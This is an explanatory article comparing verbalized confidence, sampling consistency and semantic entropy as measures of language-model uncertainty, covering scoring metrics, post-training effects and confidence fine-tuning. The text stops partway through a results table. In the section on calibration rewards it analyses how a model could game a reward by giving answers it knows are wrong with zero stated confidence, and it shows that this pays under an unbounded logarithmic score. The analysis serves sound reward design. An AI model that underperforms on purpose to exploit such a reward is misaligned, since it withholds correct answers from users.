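# Verbalized confidence, sampling consistency and semantic entropy as measures of a language model's uncertainty

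## What is being compared, and how the comparison is scored

Uncertainty estimation for language models means giving a model's answer a number that indicates how likely it is to be right. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, write equally fluent text whether the content is true or invented, so readers cannot tell good answers from bad ones by their style. Researchers have tried to get this number in two ways. One is to have the model state its confidence in its answer, such as "80% sure", in some cases after extra training. The other is to ask the model the same question many times and see whether its answers change, since different answers to a question with one right answer cannot all be correct.

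### Three signals from one question

Repeated sampling works because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software around it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. When the temperature is near zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time, and at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

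*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses the question "What is the capital of France?" as a worked example. Suppose ten runs give "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" four times and "London" once.

Verbalized confidence is a probability or confidence phrase that the model writes as part of its output, such as "Confidence: 80%" after the answer "Paris". Ordinary training does not tie that number to how often the model is right, and a model that is only prompted for a number tends to give one that is far too high. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, prompted Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, for its confidence on school maths problems. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but it answered 65% of the problems correctly. Trained confidence is the confidence a model reports after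 fine-tuning, which is further training on examples made for this purpose. Some systems write the number as text, while others compute it with a probe, a small added component that takes the model's internal activations as input and outputs a number.

Sampling consistency is the share of repeated answers that agree with the most common answer, or with the particular answer under judgement. Nine of the ten runs name Paris in one wording or another, so "Paris" has a consistency of 0.9 and "London" one of 0.1. For $K$ samples $a_1, \dots, a_K$ with most common answer $\hat{a}$, the majority version is

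$$\mathrm{SC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}].$$

When answers are too long to match exactly, some researchers instead average the similarity between all pairs of answers. The consistency score depends on the sampling temperature as well as the model. At temperatures near zero, almost any model almost always gives the same answer, whether it is right or wrong.

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution of sampled answers after answers with the same meaning are grouped together. It is zero when every answer falls into one group and grows as the answers spread out. In the example, the entropy is 0.94 if the three strings count as different answers and 0.33 if "Paris" and "It's Paris" are grouped together. Unlike the majority share, entropy also depends on how the minority answers divide. If five of ten runs agree, consistency is 0.5 regardless of the other answers,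 but semantic entropy is 0.69 if the other five all give the same rival answer and 1.50 if they all differ from one another. High entropy means low confidence, so its sign has to be reversed for comparison with the other signals.

### What the number is for, and what it costs

A developer can use a confidence score to decide whether to ship an output, escalate it to a human or pay for a second try (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Comes from Experience*). Simply withholding low-scoring answers can make the remaining ones much more accurate. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 3B on 500 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, using a hybrid score that combined the probability of an answer's text with its agreement with other samples. Keeping only answers that scored above 0.8 raised accuracy from 60.8% to 87.1% but left 236 questions unanswered.

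Stated confidence requires one output and a few extra tokens, while sampling requires several outputs. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples often suffice, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, chose ten. Ten one-line answers take little compute, but a reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps for every sample. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. Zhang and colleagues considered ten repetitions impractical for agents, which act over many steps in a software environment. Sampling also requires a way to tell whether two outputs agree, which is easy when the answer is a city but hard when it is a long program.

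Fine-tuning a model to state its confidence moves the extra computation to training time. It requires access to the model's weights, so only the makers of closed commercial models can use it on them. Zhang and colleagues point out that it also changes the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to confidence.

### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. The first is discrimination, which is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

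Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 90%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this. It is computed by sorting the $n$ answers into bins $B_b$ by score and averaging the gap between accuracy and mean score across the bins, with each bin weighted by its size.

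$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each score $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better on both measures. Four invented answers, two right and two wrong, show how the measures differ. The ECE is calculated with ten bins of equal width.

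| | Outcome | Overconfident score | Constant score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Answer 2 | right | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Answer 3 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Answer 4 | wrong | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ECE | | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

The overconfident score puts both right answers above both wrong ones, so its AUROC is perfect. But all four values fall into the top bin, where the average score is 0.96 and the accuracy is 0.5. The constant score has no calibration error but is useless for choosing which answers to check. The rescaled score still puts the right answers above the wrong ones and changes only the numbers. Anyone with a set of graded answers can try this rescaling, but it cannot make the constant score separate right answers from wrong ones.

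The Brier score rewards both calibration and separating easy cases from hard ones. It is a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the reported probability is the true one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1973 decomposition of the score into a term for each of these properties and a base-rate term that the forecaster can't control. Because the score combines these terms, it can mislead anyone who cares only about ranking. In the table, the overconfident score ranks perfectly but has a worse Brier score than a constant.

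The value of ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Hobelsberger and colleagues used ten bins of equal width.

Real signals can split in the same way as the invented ones, with one ranking answers better and the other having the lower ECE. Hobelsberger and colleagues compared two signals from the same prompted, untrained Llama model on the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD. A single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.573 and an ECE of 0.124. Consistency over five separate samples, computed as average pairwise similarity, had a much better AUROC (0.758) but a worse ECE (0.149). The comparison is rough because it uses 638 questions for the stated confidence and 310 for consistency.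 The 0.149 also looks too low. A binned ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between the average score and accuracy, which were 61.5% and 83.2% for consistency, a gap of 0.217. Correcting the error would therefore put consistency further behind on ECE. On TriviaQA, consistency did better on both measures, so the split does not always occur.

Which score matters depends on the use. A developer who sends the least certain tenth of answers to a reviewer needs only the ranking. But if a review costs \$1 and an uncaught error costs \$20, the developer should refer every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, which requires calibrated probabilities. Del and colleagues report only AUROC, on the grounds that models' stated confidence is often on a skewed scale and that agreement between samples can take only a few values. With two samples, for example, the majority share can only be 0.5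 or 1.

### Uncertainty about a question, and about an answer

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty, which is a property of the whole distribution of possible answers, from confidence, which belongs to one specific answer. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty in this sense. In the example it is 0.33 whichever answer the user receives, so a rule that accepts answers when entropy is low would accept "London" if that were the answer returned. The share of samples that agree with the returned answer measures confidence. For "London" that share is 0.1, so a rule that requires high agreement would reject it.

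A model usually states its confidence in an answer it has just given, but a developer can also ask for its confidence before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues studied both cases. Their P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true or false. Their P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, as estimated by a trained probe that sees only the question.

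When a study grades several answers to the same question, a question-level signal gives them all the same score, so it cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by grading one answer per question, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, and computing the entropy from ten others sampled at a temperature of 1. Semantic entropy can also be high when most of the sampled answers are correct, if the question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of naming a composite integer between 1 and 100. An integer picked at random is composite about three times in four, so ten samples may contain ten different integers, most of them correct, and still give the maximum semantic entropy.

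### A model's own errors, and hard questions

A signal can earn a high AUROC without carrying any information about the particular model that produced it, because some questions defeat nearly every model. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, define population difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that get a question wrong. For a group of $N$ models, with $s_j(p)$ equal to 1 when model $j$ solves problem $p$ and 0 when it fails, the difficulty is

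$$d(p) = 1 - \frac{s_1(p) + s_2(p) + \dots + s_N(p)}{N}.$$

The measure of difficulty was based on eight open models, excluding whichever one was under study so that its own mistakes could not affect the measure. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, a single model's semantic entropy had an average rank correlation of about 0.51 with this difficulty.

A signal that reflects only question difficulty can still have a high AUROC. Suppose a model faces 50 easy questions, which most other models answer correctly, and 50 hard ones, which most of them miss, and that it gets 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones right. Scoring every easy question 1 and every hard one 0, which can be done without running the model, gives an AUROC of 0.81. Within either group the AUROC is 0.5, because every question has the same score and the model's right answers can't be distinguished from its wrong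 ones.

To track a model's own errors, a signal must show higher confidence on questions the model gets right than on those it gets wrong, among questions that are equally hard for other models. Kadavath and colleagues raised the concern that a signal might only reflect difficulty in a footnote, and made a first attempt to test this with two models. Bao and colleagues observe that later work has mostly scored confidence signals on how well they separate correct from incorrect responses overall. A good proxy for difficulty may be enough for a developer who only wants to know when to abstain, but it is of little help in deciding whether to hand a question to another model, because it predicts that the other model will struggle too.

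### Origins

The two lines of work began within a year of each other. In May 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence next to its answers to arithmetic problems, using its accuracy on each type of problem as the target (*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*). Kadavath and colleagues followed in July with P(True) and P(IK). They also tried having the model write P(IK) as text, but saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the probe. In February 2023, Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which needs neither labels nor training. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in 2024 on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a trained probe. They claimed only that it detects confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

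None of the methods compared in that test used a model fine-tuned to state its confidence in words. This leaves three questions for the later evidence. Does such a model's stated confidence track its errors better than agreement among its samples or semantic entropy does? On which answers do the measures differ, and in particular, do they differ on consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model gives nearly every time? Does a developer who already has one of these measures learn anything by computing another?

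## How repeated answers become an uncertainty score

Sampling consistency and semantic entropy both summarize the same batch of answers. To compute either, a researcher samples $K$ answers to a question, groups them by meaning, estimates the probability of each group and reduces those probabilities to one number. Researchers can do each step differently, so two studies that report "semantic entropy" can measure noticeably different things.

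### Sampling and grouping

Studies differ in how many answers they draw and at what temperature. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at a temperature of 1, while Kuhn and colleagues had used 0.5. Bao and colleagues drew seven at 0.7, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues drew 50 at 1 in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025).

The usual test for grouping is two-way entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second, and two answers share a group if each entails the other in the context of the question. A natural language inference model, a small classifier trained on such pairs, checks for entailment. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, give the example of a question about whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a Shakespeare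 play. The answers "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" should share a group, but a strict classifier might separate them because the longer answer adds the name of the play.

The alternative is to ask a language model whether two answers match. Bao and colleagues take the answers in order. Each one joins the first group whose representative has exactly the same text or, failing that, the same meaning according to a judge model run at temperature 0. If it matches none, it starts a new group. The judge compares each answer with only one member of a group, so the order of the answers can affect the result. Bao and colleagues also discard samples that contain no usable answer, so a question with two usable samples out of seven gets an entropy of zero if those two agree, even though the model failed to answer the other five times.

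For maths problems, Nakkiran and colleagues skipped most of this by extracting the final answer with a text pattern. For other questions, they used a second model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, to reduce each response to a short standard answer.

### From groups to scores

The simplest estimate of a group's probability is its share of the samples. If group $c$ contains $n_c$ of the $K$ answers, then

$$\hat{p}_c = \frac{n_c}{K}.$$

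Anyone who can read the model's outputs can compute this. A researcher who also has the token probabilities can weight each answer by how likely the model was to write it. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length: 20 tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.12. To correct for this, researchers take the geometric mean over the $L_i$ tokens of answer $a_i$ to question $x$:

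$$\hat{p}_c = \frac{\sum_{i \in c} p(a_i \mid x)^{1/L_i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(a_i \mid x)^{1/L_i}}.$$

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) calls the entropy of the first estimate histogram semantic entropy and that of the second rescaled semantic entropy. Whichever estimate a researcher uses, the two scores are

$$\text{agreement} = \max_c \hat{p}_c, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c \hat{p}_c \ln \hat{p}_c.$$

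Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. The table shows five ways the answers could split, with entropy calculated using the counting estimate.

| Answers | Split | Agreement | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney every time | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | 6/3/1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
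| Canberra and four different rivals | 6/1/1/1/1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| Canberra and Sydney | 5/5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Ten different cities | 1 each | 0.1 | 2.30 |

In the second row, the entropy is $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$. The third row has the same agreement but a higher entropy, because the four minority answers all differ. The two scores can also rank questions differently. The model appears more confident on the 6/1/1/1/1 question than on the 5/5 question when measured by agreement, but less confident when measured by entropy.

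Neither formula uses the correct answer, so if a model is asked for the capital of Australia, ten samples of "Sydney" get the best possible score on both, just as ten samples of "Canberra" would.

Weighting by token probability can change the result considerably. In the 6/3/1 case, suppose the geometric means are 0.9 for each Canberra answer, 0.5 for each Sydney answer and 0.3 for Melbourne. The group probabilities become 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04, and the entropy drops from 0.90 to 0.67. This estimate partly counts the same evidence twice, since a likely answer already appears more often in the sample. Lamb and colleagues warn that summing may favour large groups. They also tried averaging within each group, but this was not among the three variants they found most effective.

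### Grouping errors and small samples

A single grouping mistake changes both scores. If the judge wrongly merges Sydney with Canberra in the 6/3/1 case, agreement rises to 0.9 and entropy falls to 0.33. If it splits the six Canberra answers into two groups of three, agreement falls to 0.3 and entropy rises to 1.31.

The choice of grouping method can matter just as much on real data. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) counted how often all ten sampled answers fell into a single group on 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The figure was 40% when Liu grouped answers by overlapping pairs of characters and 79% when he grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. The 40% used a similarity threshold of 0.4, and Liu reports that it would be 28% at 0.3 and 55% at 0.5. But a higher threshold is stricter and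 merges fewer answers, so it cannot produce more questions with a single group. This inconsistency makes the 40% itself hard to rely on.

Perfect grouping would not help with questions that have many right answers, such as the request for a composite number. Long outputs are also hard to group. Lin and colleagues point out that researchers built nearly all of these methods for single-turn question answering, where that problem is rare.

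The number of samples limits how much entropy can add to agreement. With two or three samples, the two scores always rank questions identically. With four, the rankings can differ, because a 2/2 split and a 2/1/1 split have the same agreement but entropies of 0.69 and 1.04. Ten samples can split in 42 ways, but agreement can take only ten values.

Small samples also miss rare answers. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its true entropy is 0.33, but ten samples will all agree about 35% of the time and give an estimate of zero. More generally, entropy computed from raw counts underestimates the true value, sometimes severely, as *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) explains in a linguistic setting. *Complexity in animal communication* (2013) gives a first-order correction, which adds $(M-1)/2K$ for $M$ observed groups and $K$ samples.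 It raises the 6/3/1 entropy from 0.90 to 1.00 and the 6/1/1/1/1 entropy from 1.23 to 1.43. The correction is zero when all the answers fall into one group, so it doesn't help where a missed answer matters most. *SENECA* (2026), which proposes an estimator for small samples, notes that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general.

One response is to draw more samples only where they are needed. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* treats the entropy as an unknown quantity with a mean and a variance, and keeps sampling until the variance reaches a chosen threshold. More samples may not be worth the extra computation if the score is used only for ranking. Lamb and colleagues varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. AUROC barely changed, while calibration improved up to about ten samples and little after that.

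### Temperature, and the answer under judgement

Temperature enters the calculation before any sampling takes place. If the model gives token $v$ a raw score $z_v$, its probability at temperature $\tau$ is

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}.$$

If a question has two possible one-token answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, those probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2. The chance that ten samples all give the more likely answer therefore falls from 55% at a temperature of 0.5 to 11% at 1 and 2% at 2.

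Semantic entropy is calculated for a question rather than for a particular answer, so a researcher also has to choose which answer to grade. In earlier work, researchers usually took that answer from a separate run at or near temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, and computed the entropy from samples at a higher temperature. The greedy answer can differ from the one most samples give. Suppose a model answers "London" with probability 0.4 and divides the other 0.6 equally among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Greedy decoding picks "London" because it has the most likely first word, although 60% of samples would say Paris. If entropy were low in such a case, it would be evidence for the answer most samples gave, not for the greedy answer the user saw.

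Lamb and colleagues compared two ways of handling this. $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{vanilla}}$ uses entropy to predict whether the greedy answer is right. $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{conf}}$ uses it to predict whether the most probable group of samples is right, so the score and the graded answer come from the same distribution. They tested both at temperatures of 1 and 0.5, and at a temperature fitted on questions with known answers. The table gives AUROC for the counting version of semantic entropy with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which was instruction-tuned but not trained to state confidence.

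| Dataset | Graded answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Top group | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| | Greedy | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | Top group | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| | Greedy | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | Top group | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |
| | Greedy | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

Changing the temperature had a much larger effect than matching the graded answer to the samples. Moving from a temperature of 1 to the fitted value raised AUROC by 0.068 to 0.211. Matching added only 0.004 to 0.073 at the fitted temperature, and it slightly lowered AUROC on SQuAD at temperature 1. Some of the gain from matching may come from the grading, because Lamb and colleagues checked up to four answers from the top group and counted the question as correct if any of them was right, but checked only one greedy answer.

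Fitting the temperature did not always help. With the token-probability version on Natural Questions and the greedy answer, AUROC was 0.737 at the fitted temperature and 0.745 at a temperature of 0.5. But a single fitted temperature did better overall than two more flexible methods, one of which learns a separate temperature for each token position. On SQuAD with the top group, that method reached an AUROC of 0.579, against 0.780 for the single temperature. Fitting requires reference answers, so semantic entropy loses some of its appeal as a method that needs no labels.

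Changing the sampling temperature could eliminate or reverse a 0.05 AUROC gap between a trained model's stated confidence and its semantic entropy.

### What post-training does to the samples

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example answers with the same kind of loss. Finally, preference training raises the probability of outputs that people prefer, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO), which works from pairs of better and worse answers.

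There is a theoretical reason to expect base models to be well calibrated. Suppose that whenever 70% of a base model's samples agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of that answer on all such questions would reduce the model's prediction loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the majority share is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They argue, with only partial proofs, that pretraining removes any such error that the model can easily learn to correct. To correct it, the model must be able to predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed. That is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a maths problem that takes ten steps.

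The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It makes no such prediction for models that have had preference training or that use chain-of-thought reasoning, which means writing out their steps before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, using two maths and two factual datasets. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were not, and were typically overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on maths. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the alternatives.

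Three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model help separate the effects of the training stages. The version trained with DPO was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. None of the three was trained to state its confidence, and agreement among sampled answers served as the confidence measure for all of them.

Liu shows that post-training can reduce the variety of a model's answers. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, all ten samples from the base version of Qwen3-14B fell into one group for 1% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the post-trained version. For those 28.5%, entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

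Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, but the evidence is weak. In a family of models based on Mistral-7B, the single-group rate was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4% after DPO. Out of 200 questions, the count rose from three to eight after DPO. In another family, Tulu-3, the rate after preference training was only 0.5%, or one question. The size of the effect depends on the model and how its developers trained it. Liu's study is also a preprint by a single independent researcher who ran compressed, 4-bit versions of the models.

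The single-group rate may also depend on answer length. When Liu raised the limit from 40 tokens to 200, the rate fell from 32% to 8% in a test on 50 questions, but a test on 200 questions with the 200-token limit still gave 33.5%.

Raising the temperature can partly reverse this. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model was badly miscalibrated and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks, but they warned that more extensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature can't fix. In Liu's tests, the single-group rate was 62% at a temperature of 0.3 and still 38% at 1.5.

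### Fine-tuning for a task

Many developers fine-tune a model on their own data without considering confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines how this affects twelve existing confidence scores. The experiments covered six models, from the small BART and Flan-T5 to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B, and three tasks: English–Afrikaans translation, SQuAD and the grade-school maths set GSM8K. Some of the scores used token probabilities. Others measured disagreement among three outputs generated with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run. The twelve scores did not include stated confidence or semantic entropy.

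The main measure was the prediction–rejection ratio. To compute it, one discards outputs from least to most confident, tracks the average quality of those that remain, and compares the area $A$ under that curve with the areas for random and perfect ordering:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

This measures ranking, although the paper calls it calibration. The ratio fell after fine-tuning in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and rose in the other 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises. The paper concludes that fine-tuning has a large effect in an unpredictable direction.

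That near-even split is partly an artefact, because average token probability rises with confidence while token entropy falls, and the paper does not put them on a common scale before counting. After fine-tuning BART on SQuAD, the ratio rose by 0.626 for token probability and fell by 0.638 for token entropy. Both changes mean the model's certainty tracked the quality of its answers better, but the paper counts the first as an improvement and the second as a decline.

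Eight of the twelve scores have an unambiguous direction. With their signs aligned, the published changes show that ranking improved in 47 of 48 cases on SQuAD and 40 of 48 on translation, but in only 13 of 48 on maths. Two of the eight scores measure disagreement between repeated runs, and they improved in 11 of 12 cases on SQuAD, 10 of 12 on translation and 2 of 12 on maths. So fine-tuning changed the link between confidence and quality, and the direction of the change depended largely on the task.

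Much of the change probably reflects models learning to do the task, since some were not attempting it before training. When the comparison started from the model after one pass through the training data, only two of the 110 recorded declines were significant. The ratio could still fall by as much as 0.290 from one pass to the next. Varying the number of training examples from 100 to 2,000 made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations, or 13 when the number of training steps was held constant.

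Token probabilities also tended to rise whether or not the answers got better. For Llama 3.1-8B on SQuAD, confidence rose and answers got worse on 51% of test items between the first pass and the end of training, while confidence fell and answers got better on 12%. The paper reports that disagreement between repeated runs tended towards underconfidence instead. That finding is based on variance, which falls as confidence rises, so the same sign problem may affect it.

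Agreement can also be a training target. The method in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) samples a group of answers to each training question, then checks each one against the reference answer and the other samples. One reward favours correct answers, and a second favours agreement among samples on correct answers but not on wrong ones. Training therefore changes how agreement relates to correctness, without the model ever stating a confidence.

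Fine-tuning can therefore change the sampled scores as well as the stated ones. If a model is trained to state its confidence and its stated confidence then outperforms its semantic entropy, the stated confidence may have improved, or the samples may have become less informative. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to compute the sampling scores before and after training.

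## How fine-tuning on correctness teaches a model to state confidence

Nobody knows the true probability that a particular answer is right, so developers have no ready-made confidence target for training a model. They do have grades, which mark each answer as right (1) or wrong (0). Methods that use grades differ in how they turn them into a target. The main alternative to using grades is to take the target from the model's own sampled answers.

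### From groups of questions to single answers

In their 2022 experiment with GPT-3, Lin, Hilton and Evans measured the model's accuracy on each type of arithmetic problem and trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence. If GPT-3 solved 70% of one type, the target was 70% for every problem of that type, including those it got wrong. A model can match these targets exactly by recognising the type of problem, so they teach it how difficult each type is but not how to tell right answers from wrong ones within a type.

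*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects that this approach treats all questions in a group as equivalent. Suppose that, for one type of problem, the model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. A stated confidence of 70% is then calibrated for the type as a whole but wrong for every problem in it.

ConfTuner uses the grade of each individual answer. The model writes an answer, then "Confidence:", then a percentage. At the position of the percentage, the method takes the model's probabilities for the tokens 0 to 100 and rescales them to sum to 1. If $w_i$ is the rescaled probability of token $i$, $N$ is 100 and $y$ is the grade, the loss is

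$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} w_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

Li and colleagues' loss, the tokenized Brier score, is the average Brier score a model would get if it drew its confidence at random from the probabilities it gives to the confidence tokens. If the model answers wrongly and gives probability 0.9 to "90" and 0.1 to "10", its loss is 0.73. Training reduces this loss by shifting probability towards lower numbers. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when all the probability is on the token nearest the true chance of being correct, such as "67" for a chance of 0.667.

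Ordinary fine-tuning on the same grades would use training text with "100" after right answers and "0" after wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time, and cannot tell when, would learn to write "100" with probability 0.7 and "0" with probability 0.3. Those token probabilities are accurate, but the reader sees only a 0 or a 100, and the expected Brier score is 0.42. Writing "70" every time would lower it to 0.21. The tokenized Brier score trains the model to write "70" because it scores the value of the number rather than whether the token matches the training text.

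Li and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, then tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets. All three models stated their confidence as text. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041, and the average over the five datasets fell from 0.277 to 0.108. The average fell from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, training left Qwen's ECE at 0.130. When the models trained on percentages had to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead, they also ranked their answers better than the baselines did.

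### A reward for answers and confidence together

ConfTuner trains the confidence with a differentiable loss. Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many solutions and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a solid solution. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. For an answer with grade $y$ and a written confidence $q$, the reward is

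$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

| | $q = 0$ | $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |

A model might seem able to exploit this reward by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating zero confidence in them. The average reward shows why that does not pay. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

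The best report is $q = p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.64, and one with a 60% chance earns 0.36, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be correct. But the incentive to improve is weaker on hard questions. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the average reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.1 in both cases.

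Damani and colleagues show that this result holds for bounded proper scoring rules but fails for the logarithmic score, which is proper but unbounded. With that score, a model that has probability $p$ of being right and states $p$ as its confidence receives an average reward of $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is −0.19 when $p = 0.5$. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero receives 0, so the model would get a higher average reward by answering wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

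Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the RLCR reward from the needs of users. Suppose a user wants to see an answer only if its stated confidence is at least $t$. The model scores 1 for showing a right answer, −1 for showing a wrong one and $2t - 1$ for withholding its answer. Averaged over all values of $t$ between 0 and 1, the score is $2qy - q^2$, which is equivalent to the RLCR reward. Wu and colleagues had first tried putting $t$ in the prompt and rewarding the model accordingly, but its refusal rate barely changed with $t$. Some reinforcement learning algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. Wu and colleagues tested the critic as a non-verbal source of confidence and found it a strong baseline.

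Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then stated its confidence as a number. They compared this model with one trained only for correctness, whose confidence they measured in several ways. The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages over six datasets not used in training.

| Training | Confidence readout | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
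|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Written number, prompted | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness only | Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness only | Separate trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
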